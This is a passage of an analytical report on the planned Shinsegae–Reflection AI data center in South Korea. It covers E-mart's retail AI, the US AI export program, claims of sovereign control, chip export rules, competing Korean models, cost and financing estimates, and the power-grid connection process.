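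This is the best argument for covering all six areas with one system. The retailer could use the same forecast to send spare packs to a busier shop by van, or to send an app offer to customers who often buy fish. If the packs needed a discount every evening, a buyer could look for a supplier of smaller ones. All of these uses depend on accurate stock records. If the shop really had 25 packs left instead of 40, the best discount in the table would be 20 percent.

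### Use in E-mart's shops since April

E-mart already calculates discounts in this way without Reflection AI. By July 2026, its "AI fresh markdown" system, which sets discounts based on sales and the amount on the shelf, covered seafood in 129 shops and prepared food in 99, according to *'리테일 AI' 첫발 뗀 이마트 vs 롯데마트…주도권은 누구 손에* (윤, 2026). E-mart was considering extending it that year to farm produce, meat and goods that aren't fresh. At the end of April, E-mart was also using AI cameras at 923 checkouts in 58 shops to detect unscanned items and other errors. Reflection AI's staff were due to start discussing the retail project with E-mart at about that time, so the cameras can't be a result of it.

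구 (2026) reported in September, in *신동빈 'AX'·정용진 '동맹'…같은 듯 다른 AI 승부수*, that E-mart also has a chatbot that handles at least half of customer complaints, and that its staff have AI agents for product development, logistics and finance. Reflection AI would have to improve on these tools or connect them to make a difference in the shops.

No report up to late November describes a Reflection AI system in use in an E-mart store. 윤 in July and 구 in September both described the six-area project as one Shinsegae was still pursuing. In November a group official told No, "We intend to apply AI to E-mart", and gave delivery and analysis of customers' shopping as examples.

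## The American AI export program and Korean control of the system

Howard Lutnick went to the March signing to promote a program his department was building to sell American AI abroad. Shinsegae presented the data center as that program's first case. It also described the data center as a "sovereign" system under Korean control, which is in tension with the program's purpose of spreading American technology.

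### What the executive order offers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025. It aims to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from American adversaries and to secure America's "continued technological dominance", in the words of the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The order told the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program and to invite proposals from consortia, groups of companies that apply together. Each must offer a "full-stack" package, which has five parts:

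- hardware such as chips and servers, along with data storage, cloud services and networking
- systems that collect, prepare and label data
- AI models
- security for those models
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or education

A proposal must also name its target countries, list the federal help requested and outline who will build, own and operate the data centers. The cloud software company Salesforce leads one successful consortium. The package combines Salesforce's cloud, a data management product, models from Salesforce and other companies, and a platform for AI agents, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026).

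Industry must lead each consortium. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026), one company serves as the anchor member, and foreign companies can join within limits. The commerce secretary makes the selection after consulting the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the White House science office.

American diplomats then offer the selected packages to foreign buyers, and the government reviews their export licenses faster. Federal agencies can also support the packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, feasibility studies and political risk insurance, which covers losses from events such as a government seizing a project. For the Shinsegae project, faster licensing would help Reflection AI deliver the GPUs, and federal loans could help Shinsegae raise the money.

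None of this support is automatic, and the order gives companies no right they could enforce in court. In July 2026 the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports Program* (2026) promised coordinated federal support for selected packages but said only that this support "may include" financing and faster licensing.

### Whether the program has selected the project

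Shinsegae called its partnership the first representative case of cooperation under the program. According to 최, the company also explained why the Commerce Department had "chosen" Reflection AI as an exporter, but the program's timetable shows that the department can't have formally selected it.

| Date | Export program | Shinsegae project |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Trump signs the order | |
| October 2025 | Commerce asks the public how the program should work | |
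| December 2025 | | Laskin proposes working together |
| 16 March 2026 | Commerce announces a call for proposals | The partners sign the memorandum |
| 1 April to 30 June 2026 | Consortia submit 78 applications | The partners add a retail project |
| 3 September 2026 | Commerce has not yet named any consortium | Chung attends the Foundry School launch |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce names the first 33 consortia | |
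| 30 November 2026 | Applications open for single deals | |

The public consultation in the Federal Register (2025) covered basic questions, such as how companies should form consortia and how officials should judge proposals. On the day of the signing, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a call for proposals (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026), which it issued on 1 April, according to DLA Piper. The department could not have chosen a winner before it accepted applications. In September ZDNet Korea wrote, more cautiously, that the project had been "introduced as" the program's first. The phrase "first case" therefore describes how Shinsegae presented the project, with Lutnick's public encouragement.

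The November list doesn't settle the project's status either, because its 33 selections are for "pre-set" consortia, whose packages American officials can offer to any suitable buyer. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* didn't require applicants to have a foreign customer. Even if Reflection AI belonged to one of the 33 consortia, the selection would cover a package for sale, not a particular data center in Korea.

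The program's second route fits the project better. Companies can form an "on-demand" consortium for one identified deal, and they need to cover only the layers that the deal requires. This route opened on 30 November, under the program's new name, the American SI Exports Program. (A later executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.)

The U.S. Department of Commerce aims to take at most 14 business days to check that a proposal is complete and at most 60 more days to decide on it. If on-demand proposals follow the same timetable, one submitted on the opening day should receive an answer by mid-February 2027. In the first round, complete proposals submitted on the last day, 30 June, should have received answers by about 19 September on that timetable, but the first selections came two months later.

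Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil argued in June that the government should use the program as a tool of foreign policy, but that it risks becoming a way to approve deals that companies would make anyway (Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*). Their criticism applies to this project because Laskin and Chung began discussing a partnership months before anyone could apply to the program. If the project were later selected, that would be little evidence that the program had created the deal. Selection could still affect whether the data center gets built, since the partners have yet to settle its financing.

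### Pax Silica and Foundry School

The State Department has separately supported the partnership through Pax Silica, a group of countries that the United States launched in December 2025 to cooperate on economic security. The group aims to reorganize the supply of chips, AI, advanced manufacturing and energy around the United States and friendly countries. Its members include South Korea, Japan, Australia, Singapore, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

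American officials announced new Pax Silica initiatives in Washington in June 2026 (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). In August, the State Department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

Foundry School, another part of Pax Silica, is a training program that the State Department designed with Stanford University. It will teach entrepreneurs, engineers and future leaders in advanced manufacturing. Vice President J.D. Vance and the State Department invited Chung to its launch on 3 September 2026, where Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke. The heads of the memory maker Micron and the chip equipment maker Applied Materials also attended.

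Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who hosted the event, called the Shinsegae partnership an important milestone in cooperation between the two countries and described Chung as a dependable partner in the AI supply chain alliance. Laskin, one of the speakers, presented the partnership as an example of how the United States and its allies work together in practice.

The Korean press got these remarks from Shinsegae, which had an interest in passing them on. They are still useful evidence that a second American department wanted to be associated with the project. But Foundry School is a training program, and neither ZDNet Korea's account of the launch nor Lee's mentions money, GPUs or an export license for the data center.

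### The argument for calling it sovereign

Shinsegae argues that organizations outside the United States will adopt American AI only if they don't have to fear losing their data. They therefore need a model they can change and run under their own control, such as an open-weight one. At the signing, Laskin promised infrastructure that Korea could develop further on its own. In October he put the general argument more strongly: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it’s open" (Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*).

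In March this was a promise about a model that nobody could download. Reflection AI released the weights of Beam, its first open model, on 16 October. Beam has 501 billion parameters, according to Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, and that number makes it possible to estimate what a Korean user would need to run it. Each parameter takes up two bytes in a common format, so the weights need about

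501 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1,000 gigabytes

of memory. Suppose a server has eight GPUs with 192 gigabytes each, or 1,536 gigabytes in total. One such server could hold the whole model and have about a third of its memory left for handling requests. A ministry with many users would need more servers, but it would not need anything close to 250 megawatts.

This supports the partners' argument about the model but weakens their argument for the data center. A ministry can get most of the control that open weights offer by running Beam itself, without waiting for Shinsegae to find a site. A large data center adds capacity, which matters for serving millions of people or retraining a big model.

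Open weights also give users more power to run and change a model than to inspect it. Korean engineers can test Beam as often as they like, including on questions they would not want to send to a foreign company, and trace which internal values change as it produces an answer. But no one can work out everything the model will do by reading its 501 billion weights, so their tests could miss a harmful behavior that appears only in rare situations.

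Open weights do not protect data by themselves. When a bank sends loan applications to a model, whoever runs the servers may be able to see them, whether the model is open or closed. Open weights help because they let the bank choose who runs the servers, or run them itself. If the bank used the planned AI cloud, it would give up part of that advantage and rely on the joint venture's security and contracts.

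### American chips and American rules

The GPUs would come from Nvidia, and the US government decides where Nvidia may send them. It tightened the rules again in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added a license requirement for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. South Korea isn't one of the five, so this part of the rule doesn't affect the project.

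Another part could. It requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center, "wherever located", that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. The requirement continues after delivery, so a data center in Korea would need a license if it began selling that much computing power to a Chinese company years later. Data centers also have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

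This would matter for one possible customer, Gmarket, which belongs to Shinsegae's joint venture with China's Alibaba. If Gmarket rented a large amount of computing power from the data center, lawyers would have to work out whether Gmarket counted as Chinese under the rule. The rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products to shoppers, so much of an online shop's use of AI might be allowed, but the exemption would not cover training a large general-purpose model for Alibaba.

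The US government would have a say in whom a data center on Korean land could serve, which would affect Korean control of the system. It can also change its rules quickly. The November rule took effect on publication, before a 60-day public comment period. It also formally repealed a worldwide licensing rule that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 but no one had ever enforced. Because Shinsegae and Reflection AI plan to build in phases, each later shipment of GPUs would depend on the American rules in force at the time.

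Reflection AI has close ties to the US government. In May 2026 it was one of seven companies to win Pentagon AI contracts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026), and it has agreements with several other federal agencies (Forlini, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, 2026). These ties probably help it obtain export licenses, but they also give the government influence over a company on which the data center would depend.

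Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was missing from the list in the same Pentagon announcement because the Trump administration had designated it a supply chain risk in February. An American AI company can therefore lose its government's favor within months. If that happened to Reflection AI, Korean users could still run the versions of its model they had already downloaded, which is an argument for open weights.

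### Who controls each layer

One test of sovereignty is what Korea would still have if the American companies left or the US government made them stop.

| Layer | Who controls it | What Korea would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Shinsegae, subject to Korean permits and the Korean grid | All of it |
| Chips | Their owner for daily use, Nvidia for supply and the US government for exports | The installed GPUs, if the venture owned them, but no assured replacements |
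| Model | Reflection AI for new versions, users for the copies they hold | Every version already downloaded |
| Operation | Not settled between the partners | Whatever Korean staff had learned to do themselves |
| Data | Customers and the operator, under Korean law and possibly American law | Data and adapted models stored in Korea |

Korea would be much better off than a country that uses a closed model over the internet, because that country would lose the service at once. But the data center's GPUs would slowly wear out, and both they and the downloaded model would fall behind newer versions. Korean engineers could adapt Beam further, though they would eventually need to train a successor themselves.

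Operation is the layer where Shinsegae could gain the most from careful negotiation. The partners have given differing accounts of who would run the equipment. If only Reflection AI's engineers ran it, Korea could struggle to keep thousands of GPUs working together after they left, even if it owned every machine. The joint venture's contract could require Reflection AI to train Korean staff and hand over its operating software and manuals, which would cost little compared with the GPUs.

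The choice of operator also affects whether US authorities could obtain the data. The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, lets them use a court order or warrant to demand data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if the servers are abroad. Keeping the data in Korea would not rule this out if Reflection AI could access it. Customers could reduce the risk by encrypting their data and holding the keys themselves, but a model generally has to work on unencrypted text, so they would still have to trust the operator. Putting a Korean company in sole charge of the servers would be a stronger safeguard.

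### South Korea's own models

The Korean government has taken another approach by funding Korean foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt to particular tasks. In August 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to develop them, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage. The ministry offered help with GPUs, data and hiring, and planned to eliminate teams in stages.

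It dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026 and added a startup, Motif Technologies, in February, which brought the number of teams to four. The first entries included a model from SK Telecom with 519 billion parameters, slightly more than Beam has. Korean companies can therefore train models on this scale, although a model's size is a poor guide to its quality.

The ministry eliminated Naver because its model processed images with a component that used weights from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The ministry decided that this failed the competition's originality test, which required teams to train their models themselves. A Korean version of Beam would fail the same test, even if Korean engineers had adapted it extensively. But the test applied only to the competition and doesn't prevent government agencies from buying services based on foreign models.

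Shinsegae argued in March that Reflection AI's approach was in line with Seoul's support for sovereign AI, and that open-weight models were the best realistic choice for meeting the government's goal of making Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. This is Shinsegae's interpretation of the policy, and the statement that the project has the Korean government's support also comes from the partners, in their joint release. A government ministry pays Korean companies to train models from scratch, so it evidently considers that approach realistic too.

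The two efforts would compete for government agencies, which Shinsegae wants as customers for its AI cloud, according to MLex's *Reflection AI, Shinsegae partner to build large AI data center* (2026). Teams in the ministry's program have also released their models' weights, so a Korean agency could run and change those models as freely as Beam. Reflection AI would have to win on quality, cost or service, and an agency worried about foreign influence would have a reason to choose a Korean model if the two were close.

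The Korean developers are hardly more independent on chips, since they also train on Nvidia GPUs and face the same American export rules. Their advantage is in the model and the engineers, because the people who could build the next version work in Korea.

The joint venture could avoid some of this competition by offering Korean models alongside Reflection AI's. The same GPUs can run either, and customers could choose a model for each task. That would make the data center more sovereign in the ministry's sense and easier to sell to government agencies. It would also make Reflection AI less important to the venture, which may be why the March announcement mentions only that company's models.

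## What the data center would cost and who would pay

Shinsegae and Reflection AI have not published a cost for the data center, and press figures are rough. The *Wall Street Journal* valued the project at "billions of dollars" the day before the signing, according to DigitalToday. In July 2026, *롯데는 '본업' 신세계는 '신사업'* (진, 2026) put the total at 10 trillion won or more. That figure was already circulating, and 진 did not say who had calculated it.

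Ten trillion won is about $7 billion at 1,400 won to the dollar, roughly the rate in October. The two reports are therefore consistent, but "billions of dollars" could also mean half or twice that amount.

### What 10 trillion won would buy

Spread over the planned capacity, the estimate comes to

10 trillion won / 250 MW = 40 billion won per megawatt,

or about $29 million. It may be low. Hussain (2026), in *Korea's sovereign AI factory is really a $10B financing story*, put the financing of Naver's 200-megawatt AI factory at about $10 billion, which is $50 million per megawatt. At that rate Shinsegae's data center would cost 17.5 trillion won, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

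The partners have not divided the cost between the building and the GPUs, so the split below rests on round assumptions. Suppose the building, with its electrical equipment and cooling, costs 15 billion won per megawatt. Suppose each GPU costs 70 million won ($50,000), including its share of the rack, and take the middle estimate of 96,000 GPUs. Then

building and electrical plant: 250 × 15 billion = 3.75 trillion won

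GPUs: 96,000 × 70 million = 6.72 trillion won

for a total of about 10.5 trillion won, before the price of the land. The GPUs make up nearly two-thirds of it, and their price moves the total more than anything else:

| Cost per GPU, with its share of the rack | GPUs (trillion won) | Building and plant (trillion won) | Total (trillion won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million won | 4.8 | 3.75 | 8.6 |
| 70 million won | 6.7 | 3.75 | 10.5 |
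| 100 million won | 9.6 | 3.75 | 13.4 |

The press figure is therefore plausible if it includes the GPUs. If it excludes them, the building alone would cost 40 billion won per megawatt, well over twice the cost assumed here.

The exchange rate is another risk, because the venture would probably pay for the GPUs in dollars. On these assumptions the GPUs cost $4.8 billion, so a 100-won change in the price of a dollar would raise or lower their cost by 480 billion won, about one and a half times E-mart's operating profit in 2025. A change of that size is not unusual. Korean reporters converted dollars at about 1,500 won in July and 1,400 in October.

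Building in phases would reduce the initial cost, but it would save less on the site and power supply than on the GPUs. In the last column of the next table, preparing the full site and its main substation is assumed to make up a third of the cost of the building and plant.

| First phase | GPUs | Cost if everything scales evenly (trillion won) | Cost with early work for the full site (trillion won) |
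|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 19,000 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 100 MW | 38,000 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 250 MW | 96,000 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Starting with 50 megawatts would give the venture a fifth of the capacity for about 30 percent of the cost. It would still be a large project relative to E-mart's finances.

### E-mart's finances

Ten trillion won is 31 times E-mart's operating profit in 2025 and 22 times the 446 billion won that Hanwha's analyst was forecasting for 2026. E-mart generates more cash than it reports as operating profit, because accountants deduct a yearly non-cash charge for wear on buildings and equipment. But it can't put all of that cash into something new, because it has to keep spending on its shops.

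*이마트, 美콘텐츠 베팅에 1.36조…SSG까지 두달 새 2.2조 썼다* (김, 2026) reports that E-mart also spent 2.2 trillion won in two months on a Hollywood merger and SSG.com shares. The merger accounted for 1.36 trillion won. The total is nearly seven years of operating profit at the 2025 level. Song Young-jin, an analyst at the credit rating agency NICE, wrote in a 7 October report on the Hollywood investment that the partnership should broaden E-mart's business, but its financial burden was expected to grow again.

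A rating agency's opinion affects the interest rate that lenders charge. If E-mart guaranteed 7 trillion won of loans and the rate rose by one percentage point, the extra interest would be 70 billion won a year, more than a fifth of E-mart's 2025 operating profit.

Shinsegae Property, E-mart's real estate subsidiary, looks healthier. According to *신세계그룹 정용진 책임경영 첫 번째 대형 시험대 섰다* (안, 2026), its net debt fell by 20.8 percent in 2025, to 1.07 trillion won, and its operating profit more than tripled to 467 billion won. Net debt was 1.9 times earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA), a rough measure of yearly cash earnings, down from 5.6 times a year earlier.

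Those earnings make the company look more profitable than it is, as 안 also pointed out, because they include one-off items such as the sale of a stake in its Starfield Cheongna development and gains in the value of financial assets. Its operations generated only 182 billion won in cash, and its net debt was almost six times that. Shinsegae Property also spent 306 billion won on investments in the same year, so it already relied on outside money before the data center.

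### The group's other commitments

The Hollywood investment shows how the group pays for a project it can't fund from its own cash. On 6 October 2026 Shinsegae said it would put $1 billion into Paramount Skydance's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. *Shinsegae backs Paramount’s Warner Bros. takeover with $1b* (Kan, 2026) describes the aim as bringing film franchises into the group's malls, membership programs and a planned theme park. An American subsidiary of Shinsegae Property bought RB Tentpole, an investment company that takes new shares in the merged business. The group will own less than 5 percent of that business, according to *新世界、10億ドルを投資してワーナー買収に参加* (チョン, 2026).

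선 reported in November that the group was trying to raise 1 trillion won of the 1.4 trillion from outside. The group would have to repay that money. Shinsegae's stake is too small to give it much say over dividends, so the repayments may have to come from its other businesses. If lenders to the data center asked the group for a guarantee, they would look at those businesses too.

The property developments are larger. They include the theme park at Hwaseong, a bus terminal in eastern Seoul and two Starfield malls, and Shinsegae Property plans to invest 13 trillion won in them by 2030. BizHanKook's *Will Chung Yong-jin's 'Responsibility Management' Pass Its First Test with 'Starbay City'?* puts the cost of Starbay City, the Hwaseong development, at 9.5 trillion won and reports that its construction schedule has already slipped. The two totals overlap, so they can't be added together.

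The hotel venture with OKO Group is modest by comparison. The partners plan to develop hotels and residences under the Aman and Janu brands in Asia and North America, according to 조. 유 pointed out that E-mart also needs to spend heavily to turn some hypermarkets into Starfield Markets, which combine a grocery shop with leisure space.

| Project | Reported size (trillion won) | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
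| Data center | 10 or more | Not settled |
| Property developments to 2030 | 13 | Shinsegae Property and outside investors |
| Warner Bros. takeover | 1.4 | Shinsegae Property, with 1 trillion to come from outside |
| SSG.com shares | about 0.8 | E-mart |
| OKO hotel venture | 0.75 | Shared with OKO Group |
| Gmarket, through Apollo Korea | 0.3 | E-mart |

Newspim's 김 seems to have based the "12 trillion won bet" on AI, content and hotels on three amounts in the table. The data center at 10 trillion won, the Warner Bros. investment at 1.4 trillion and the OKO venture at 0.75 trillion add up to 12.15 trillion. This is inferred from the amounts, but the three investments match the businesses in the headline.

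If it is right, more than four-fifths of the "bet" is a press estimate for a project with no budget. The total also includes the full cost of ventures that partners and lenders would help fund, so Shinsegae itself should spend well under 12 trillion won. But it leaves out the property developments, which would bring the group's plans to about 25 trillion won, not far below E-mart's annual sales.

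An industry source told 진 that new businesses like these require heavy early spending and have uncertain commercial results. 진 contrasted Shinsegae with its rival Lotte, which is selling weaker assets and using AI mainly to improve its existing businesses. The source considers Lotte's approach slower to show results, so neither group has avoided risk.

Shinsegae has given only general answers about funding. A Shinsegae Property official told 안 that the company plans each project's funding in steps as construction advances, and will draw on outside investors and its existing assets. The official was talking about property, and the policy is sensible for malls, but it could work for the data center too. When the group made Chung chief executive of E-mart in October, it said he would take personal charge during an industrial transition centered on AI. The statement made clear who would be responsible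 for the spending, but didn't identify the source of the money.

### Ways to finance the project

By early December 2026, the partners had not named a lender, an outside investor or a customer for the data center. BizHanKook expected the financing plan to become clear only after the partners formed the joint venture. They could combine several financing methods, and their choice would determine how much of the risk E-mart keeps.

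**Partners' equity.** Lenders usually want the owners to put in some money first, because that money absorbs the first losses. If lenders asked for 30 percent of 10 trillion won and the partners split it equally, each would contribute 1.5 trillion won. That is slightly more than Shinsegae is putting into Warner Bros. and more than half of the $2 billion Reflection AI raised in October 2025.

E-mart would struggle to raise its part of the money by selling new shares. At the price Chung paid for his mother's 10 percent stake, the company was worth about 2.1 trillion won. If E-mart issued 1.5 trillion won of new shares at that price and Chung bought none, his stake would fall from about 28.6 percent to 17 percent. To keep his stake, he would need about 430 billion won of his own. The market has also become worse for sellers. Korea's main share index closed below 5,000 on 17 November, five months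 after passing 9,000, according to the Korean news site Newsway.

Hybrid securities are a less burdensome alternative. Accountants can count these bonds as equity because the issuer can put off repaying them for a very long time. Shinsegae Property recently replaced an older issue with one that raised 100 billion won more and cut the interest rate from 6.85 to 5.80 percent. 안 took this as a sign of good demand, but the extra money equals 1 percent of the data center's estimated cost.

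**Project loans.** A project loan goes to the joint venture, and the lenders expect repayment from the data center's own income. The yearly payment on such a loan is

payment = L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where L is the amount borrowed, r the interest rate and n the number of years. For 7 trillion won at 5 percent, the rate assumed earlier, it works out as follows:

| Years to repay | Yearly payment (trillion won) |
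|---|---|
| 5 | 1.62 |
| 7 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

At the $2 an hour and 70 percent use assumed earlier, the data center would take in about 1.65 trillion won a year. If electricity, staff and repairs used up a third of that, 1.1 trillion won would remain, enough to repay the ten-year loan but not the shorter ones. But ten-year-old GPUs may be worth very little, so lenders would want their money back sooner. To repay in five years, the venture would have to charge about $2.60 an hour without losing customers.

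If Shinsegae instead took two loans, repaying the building's share over 20 years and the GPUs' share over five, the payments would start at about 1.2 trillion won a year and the necessary price would fall to about $2.15. For either loan, Shinsegae would first need secure rights to the land, the permits and a power contract. Lenders might also ask it to promise to cover any cost overruns until the building was finished, which would put E-mart's money at risk when the most could go wrong.

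Infrastructure funds invest money from pension funds and insurers in assets that produce steady income for decades. Shinsegae Property already works with similar investors. A fund run by IGIS Asset Management owns 49 percent of Starfield Goyang, and Hana Financial Group and the American firm Bain Capital have invested in Starfield Cheongna. A fund that bought 49 percent of the data center's building at cost would pay about 1.8 trillion won if the building carried no debt.

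This method probably suits Shinsegae best, because the group has used it before. Shinsegae would have to give up nearly half of the rent and some control, and it would need a tenant on a long lease. The method works less well for GPUs, which lose value too quickly for an investor who wants steady income over decades.

A leasing company could buy the GPUs and rent them to the venture, cutting the initial cost by up to 6.7 trillion won. The venture would have to make the payments whether or not it found customers. Under the accounting rules for listed Korean companies, most long leases also appear on the balance sheet as liabilities, so the venture would still look indebted. If the leasing company doubted the new venture's ability to pay, it could ask E-mart for a guarantee.

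Alternatively, the tenants could bring their own GPUs, and Shinsegae would need to finance only the 3.75 trillion won for the building and plant. Korean data centers have usually worked this way and earned most of their income from renting out space, according to Samil PwC's *한국 AI 데이터센터 산업의 현재와 투자방향* (2026). Under this arrangement, however, Shinsegae would give up much of its planned AI cloud business.

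Customers can sign advance contracts to pay for a fixed amount of computing power over several years, whether or not they use it. A customer that reserved 30,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each would owe about 740 billion won a year, and a bank could lend against that commitment. Such a contract would help the project more than any other single step because it would make the loans, the leases and the fund's investment easier to obtain.

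The customer would have to be large and financially sound, and it would want a delivery date, with penalties if the venture missed it. Shinsegae can't offer a date until it has a site and a power supply. Its affiliates could sign first, but a contract with E-mart would add little security for the lenders, because E-mart would pay the venture from the same profits that are too small to fund the data center.

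## Site, electricity supply and timetable

KEPCO, South Korea's state-controlled electricity utility, approves large power connections for specific sites, so Shinsegae and Reflection AI can't get power for the data center until they choose a site.

### The joint venture and the search for a site

In March the partners planned to form their joint venture by the end of 2026. BizHanKook expected the site, power, permits and financing to become definite only after that. Lee on 4 September and 구 on 14 September reported that the partners were working on the venture and the site at the same time. On 4 December Edaily still described the data center as a project Shinsegae was pursuing alongside its foreign investments. Neither partner has announced a site or the venture's formation.

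They could still formally meet the deadline, because registering a company takes only weeks. But if the company had no land or electricity supply, registering it would do little to bring the opening date closer.

The only specific location comes from the trade directory Baxtel, whose entry *Reflection AI* lists an "Incheon Campus" in an industrial complex at Cheongna, a new town west of Seoul. The entry gives a first opening in 2028 and expansions until 2032. It is undated and cites no source, and no company statement, official or newspaper has confirmed it. Oladimeji named no site in a March article for the same directory.

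Cheongna is a plausible site because Shinsegae Property is developing a Starfield mall there and several large gas-fired power plants are nearby. However, someone compiling a directory could have inferred the location from the same facts, so the entry is worth checking but isn't evidence of a decision.

Other projects give an idea of how much land Shinsegae needs. LG's *경기도 파주에 축구장 9배 규모 초거대 IDC 짓는다* (2024) reports that LG Uplus, a telecom company, bought about 73,700 square meters for a data center in Paju, north of Seoul. The center is now planned at 200 megawatts. At the same density, 250 megawatts would need about 92,000 square meters, or roughly 13 football pitches. A denser design could use less land. The developer NFD Korea plans six 50-megawatt buildings on about 43,000 square meters in Dangjin, on the west coast south of Seoul.

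### The electricity bill

At full load, the data center would use 2.19 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as calculated earlier, about 0.4 percent of South Korea's annual use of roughly 550 terawatt-hours.

For the cost, take 180 won per kilowatt-hour, a round figure close to the average price for large industrial users after KEPCO's increase of October 2024. Then

2.19 billion kWh × 180 won ≈ 394 billion won a year,

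which is more than E-mart's whole operating profit in 2025. The estimate of project loans above set aside about 550 billion won a year for electricity, staff and repairs. At full load, electricity alone would take more than 70 percent of that.

| | If 250 MW is the whole site | If 250 MW is the computers alone (325 MW in total) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year | 2.19 TWh | 2.85 TWh |
| Cost at 180 won per kWh | 394 billion won | 512 billion won |
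| Cost at 200 won per kWh | 438 billion won | 569 billion won |
| Share of national use | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The actual bill would vary with the season and the time of day, because KEPCO charges large users more when demand is high. It would fall if customers left GPUs idle, but not in proportion, because idle machines and their cooling still use some power.

Samil PwC puts the peak demand of all Korean data centers at 1.2 gigawatts in 2025 and expects 3.3 gigawatts in 2030. The Shinsegae project's load would equal about a fifth of the 2025 figure and 8 percent of the 2030 figure.

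### How a large user gets connected

An ordinary office building takes power from KEPCO's local distribution lines, which run at 22.9 kilovolts. A data center of this size needs a higher voltage, for a reason that a short formula makes clear. In the three-phase system that utilities use, the current is approximately

I = P / (√3 × V)

where P is the power and V the voltage. For 250 megawatts the current would be about 6,300 amperes at 22.9 kilovolts but only about 940 at 154 kilovolts, the next level up in the Korean grid. The heat lost in a given wire rises with the square of the current, so the lower voltage would waste about 45 times as much. Shinsegae would therefore need a line from a 154-kilovolt substation and a substation of its own.

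The main steps are as follows:

1. Shinsegae tells KEPCO where it wants power, how much and from what date. KEPCO checks whether the nearby lines and substations have room. Since 2023 it has been able to refuse users of 5 megawatts or more if connecting them would endanger the grid.
2. Because the project exceeds 10 megawatts, Shinsegae submits a grid impact assessment under a law that took effect in June 2024. The energy ministry considers the strain on the grid along with non-technical matters, such as the benefit to the local economy.
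3. Once the project passes, Shinsegae signs a supply contract and pays a connection charge.
4. KEPCO extends its network to the site while Shinsegae builds its substation. Both need transformers, cables and switches that are in short supply worldwide.
5. KEPCO switches on the supply, and the data center increases its load as each phase opens.

The second step is where location matters most. Samil PwC gives the results for data centers from August 2024 to June 2025:

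| Area | Projects reviewed | Projects passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul and its surroundings | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Rest of the country | 14 | 10 | 71% |

These numbers are small, and projects in the two areas may have differed in size and quality, but the gap is wide enough to influence where a developer looks first for a site.

The wait for a review may be as serious a problem as the risk of refusal. The ministry received 195 applications in those 11 months and reviewed only 33, or three a month. At that pace, the other 162 would take four and a half years. Shinsegae may not wait that long, because some of those developers have probably given up and the ministry may have sped up since. Even so, a good project could wait months for a review.

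Seoul generates only 10.4 percent of the electricity it uses, and the surrounding province of Gyeonggi generates 62.5 percent of its own. Much of the rest arrives over long transmission lines from coastal power plants, and new lines take years to build because towns along the route often oppose them. Even so, about three-quarters of private data centers were in the Seoul area in 2024.

Shinsegae also faces competition for electricity. Samil PwC puts applications to KEPCO for data center power in 2027 at 7,343 megawatts, and the amount KEPCO could supply at 4,718 megawatts. The shortfall is more than ten times the 250 megawatts planned for Shinsegae's data center.

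Samil PwC published those figures in March, before the government announced a far larger program in late June. The government and companies aim to build 18.4 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2035, according to 김 (2026), in *데이터센터 18.4GW 짓는다는 정부… “수요 절반은 뻥튀기*. That is more than three times Samil PwC's figure for peak demand in 2036, 5.4 gigawatts.

Much of the announced data center capacity may never be connected to the grid. *550조 쏟아붓는 AI 데이터센터, 고객은 어디에?* (김, 2026) cites an analysis that found identified demand for only about 12 percent of the roughly 20 gigawatts of announced projects. Shinsegae has named no customer, so its project would be in the other 88 percent. If officials began to favor projects with signed customers, an advance contract would help Shinsegae get power as well as loans.

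### Incentives and the special law

The government already encourages developers to build outside the Seoul area. New data centers in certain regions get a 50 percent discount on KEPCO's connection charge, and local governments add their own incentives. Samil PwC also lists tax support for investment, favorable treatment in the grid impact assessment outside the Seoul area, and a wider choice of land to build on. The government is also relaxing rules on elevators and public artwork, which suit office buildings better than data centers.

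A special law on AI data centers would go further. In September 김 reported that the government was using the law and its wider investment program to speed up exceptions on permits and to arrange power, water and grid access in advance. For Shinsegae the most useful change would be to let officials consider several permits at once, so that one slow office didn't delay the rest. Counting on any particular exception would be unwise before the law's provisions and detailed rules are in force, because they will determine which projects qualify.

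Companies can already buy electricity directly from generators instead of from KEPCO, but only in limited ways. They can sign long-term contracts with wind and solar producers, and very large users can buy on the wholesale market. Drafts of the special law proposed a broader right for AI data centers outside the Seoul area, which could let them contract with other kinds of power plants.

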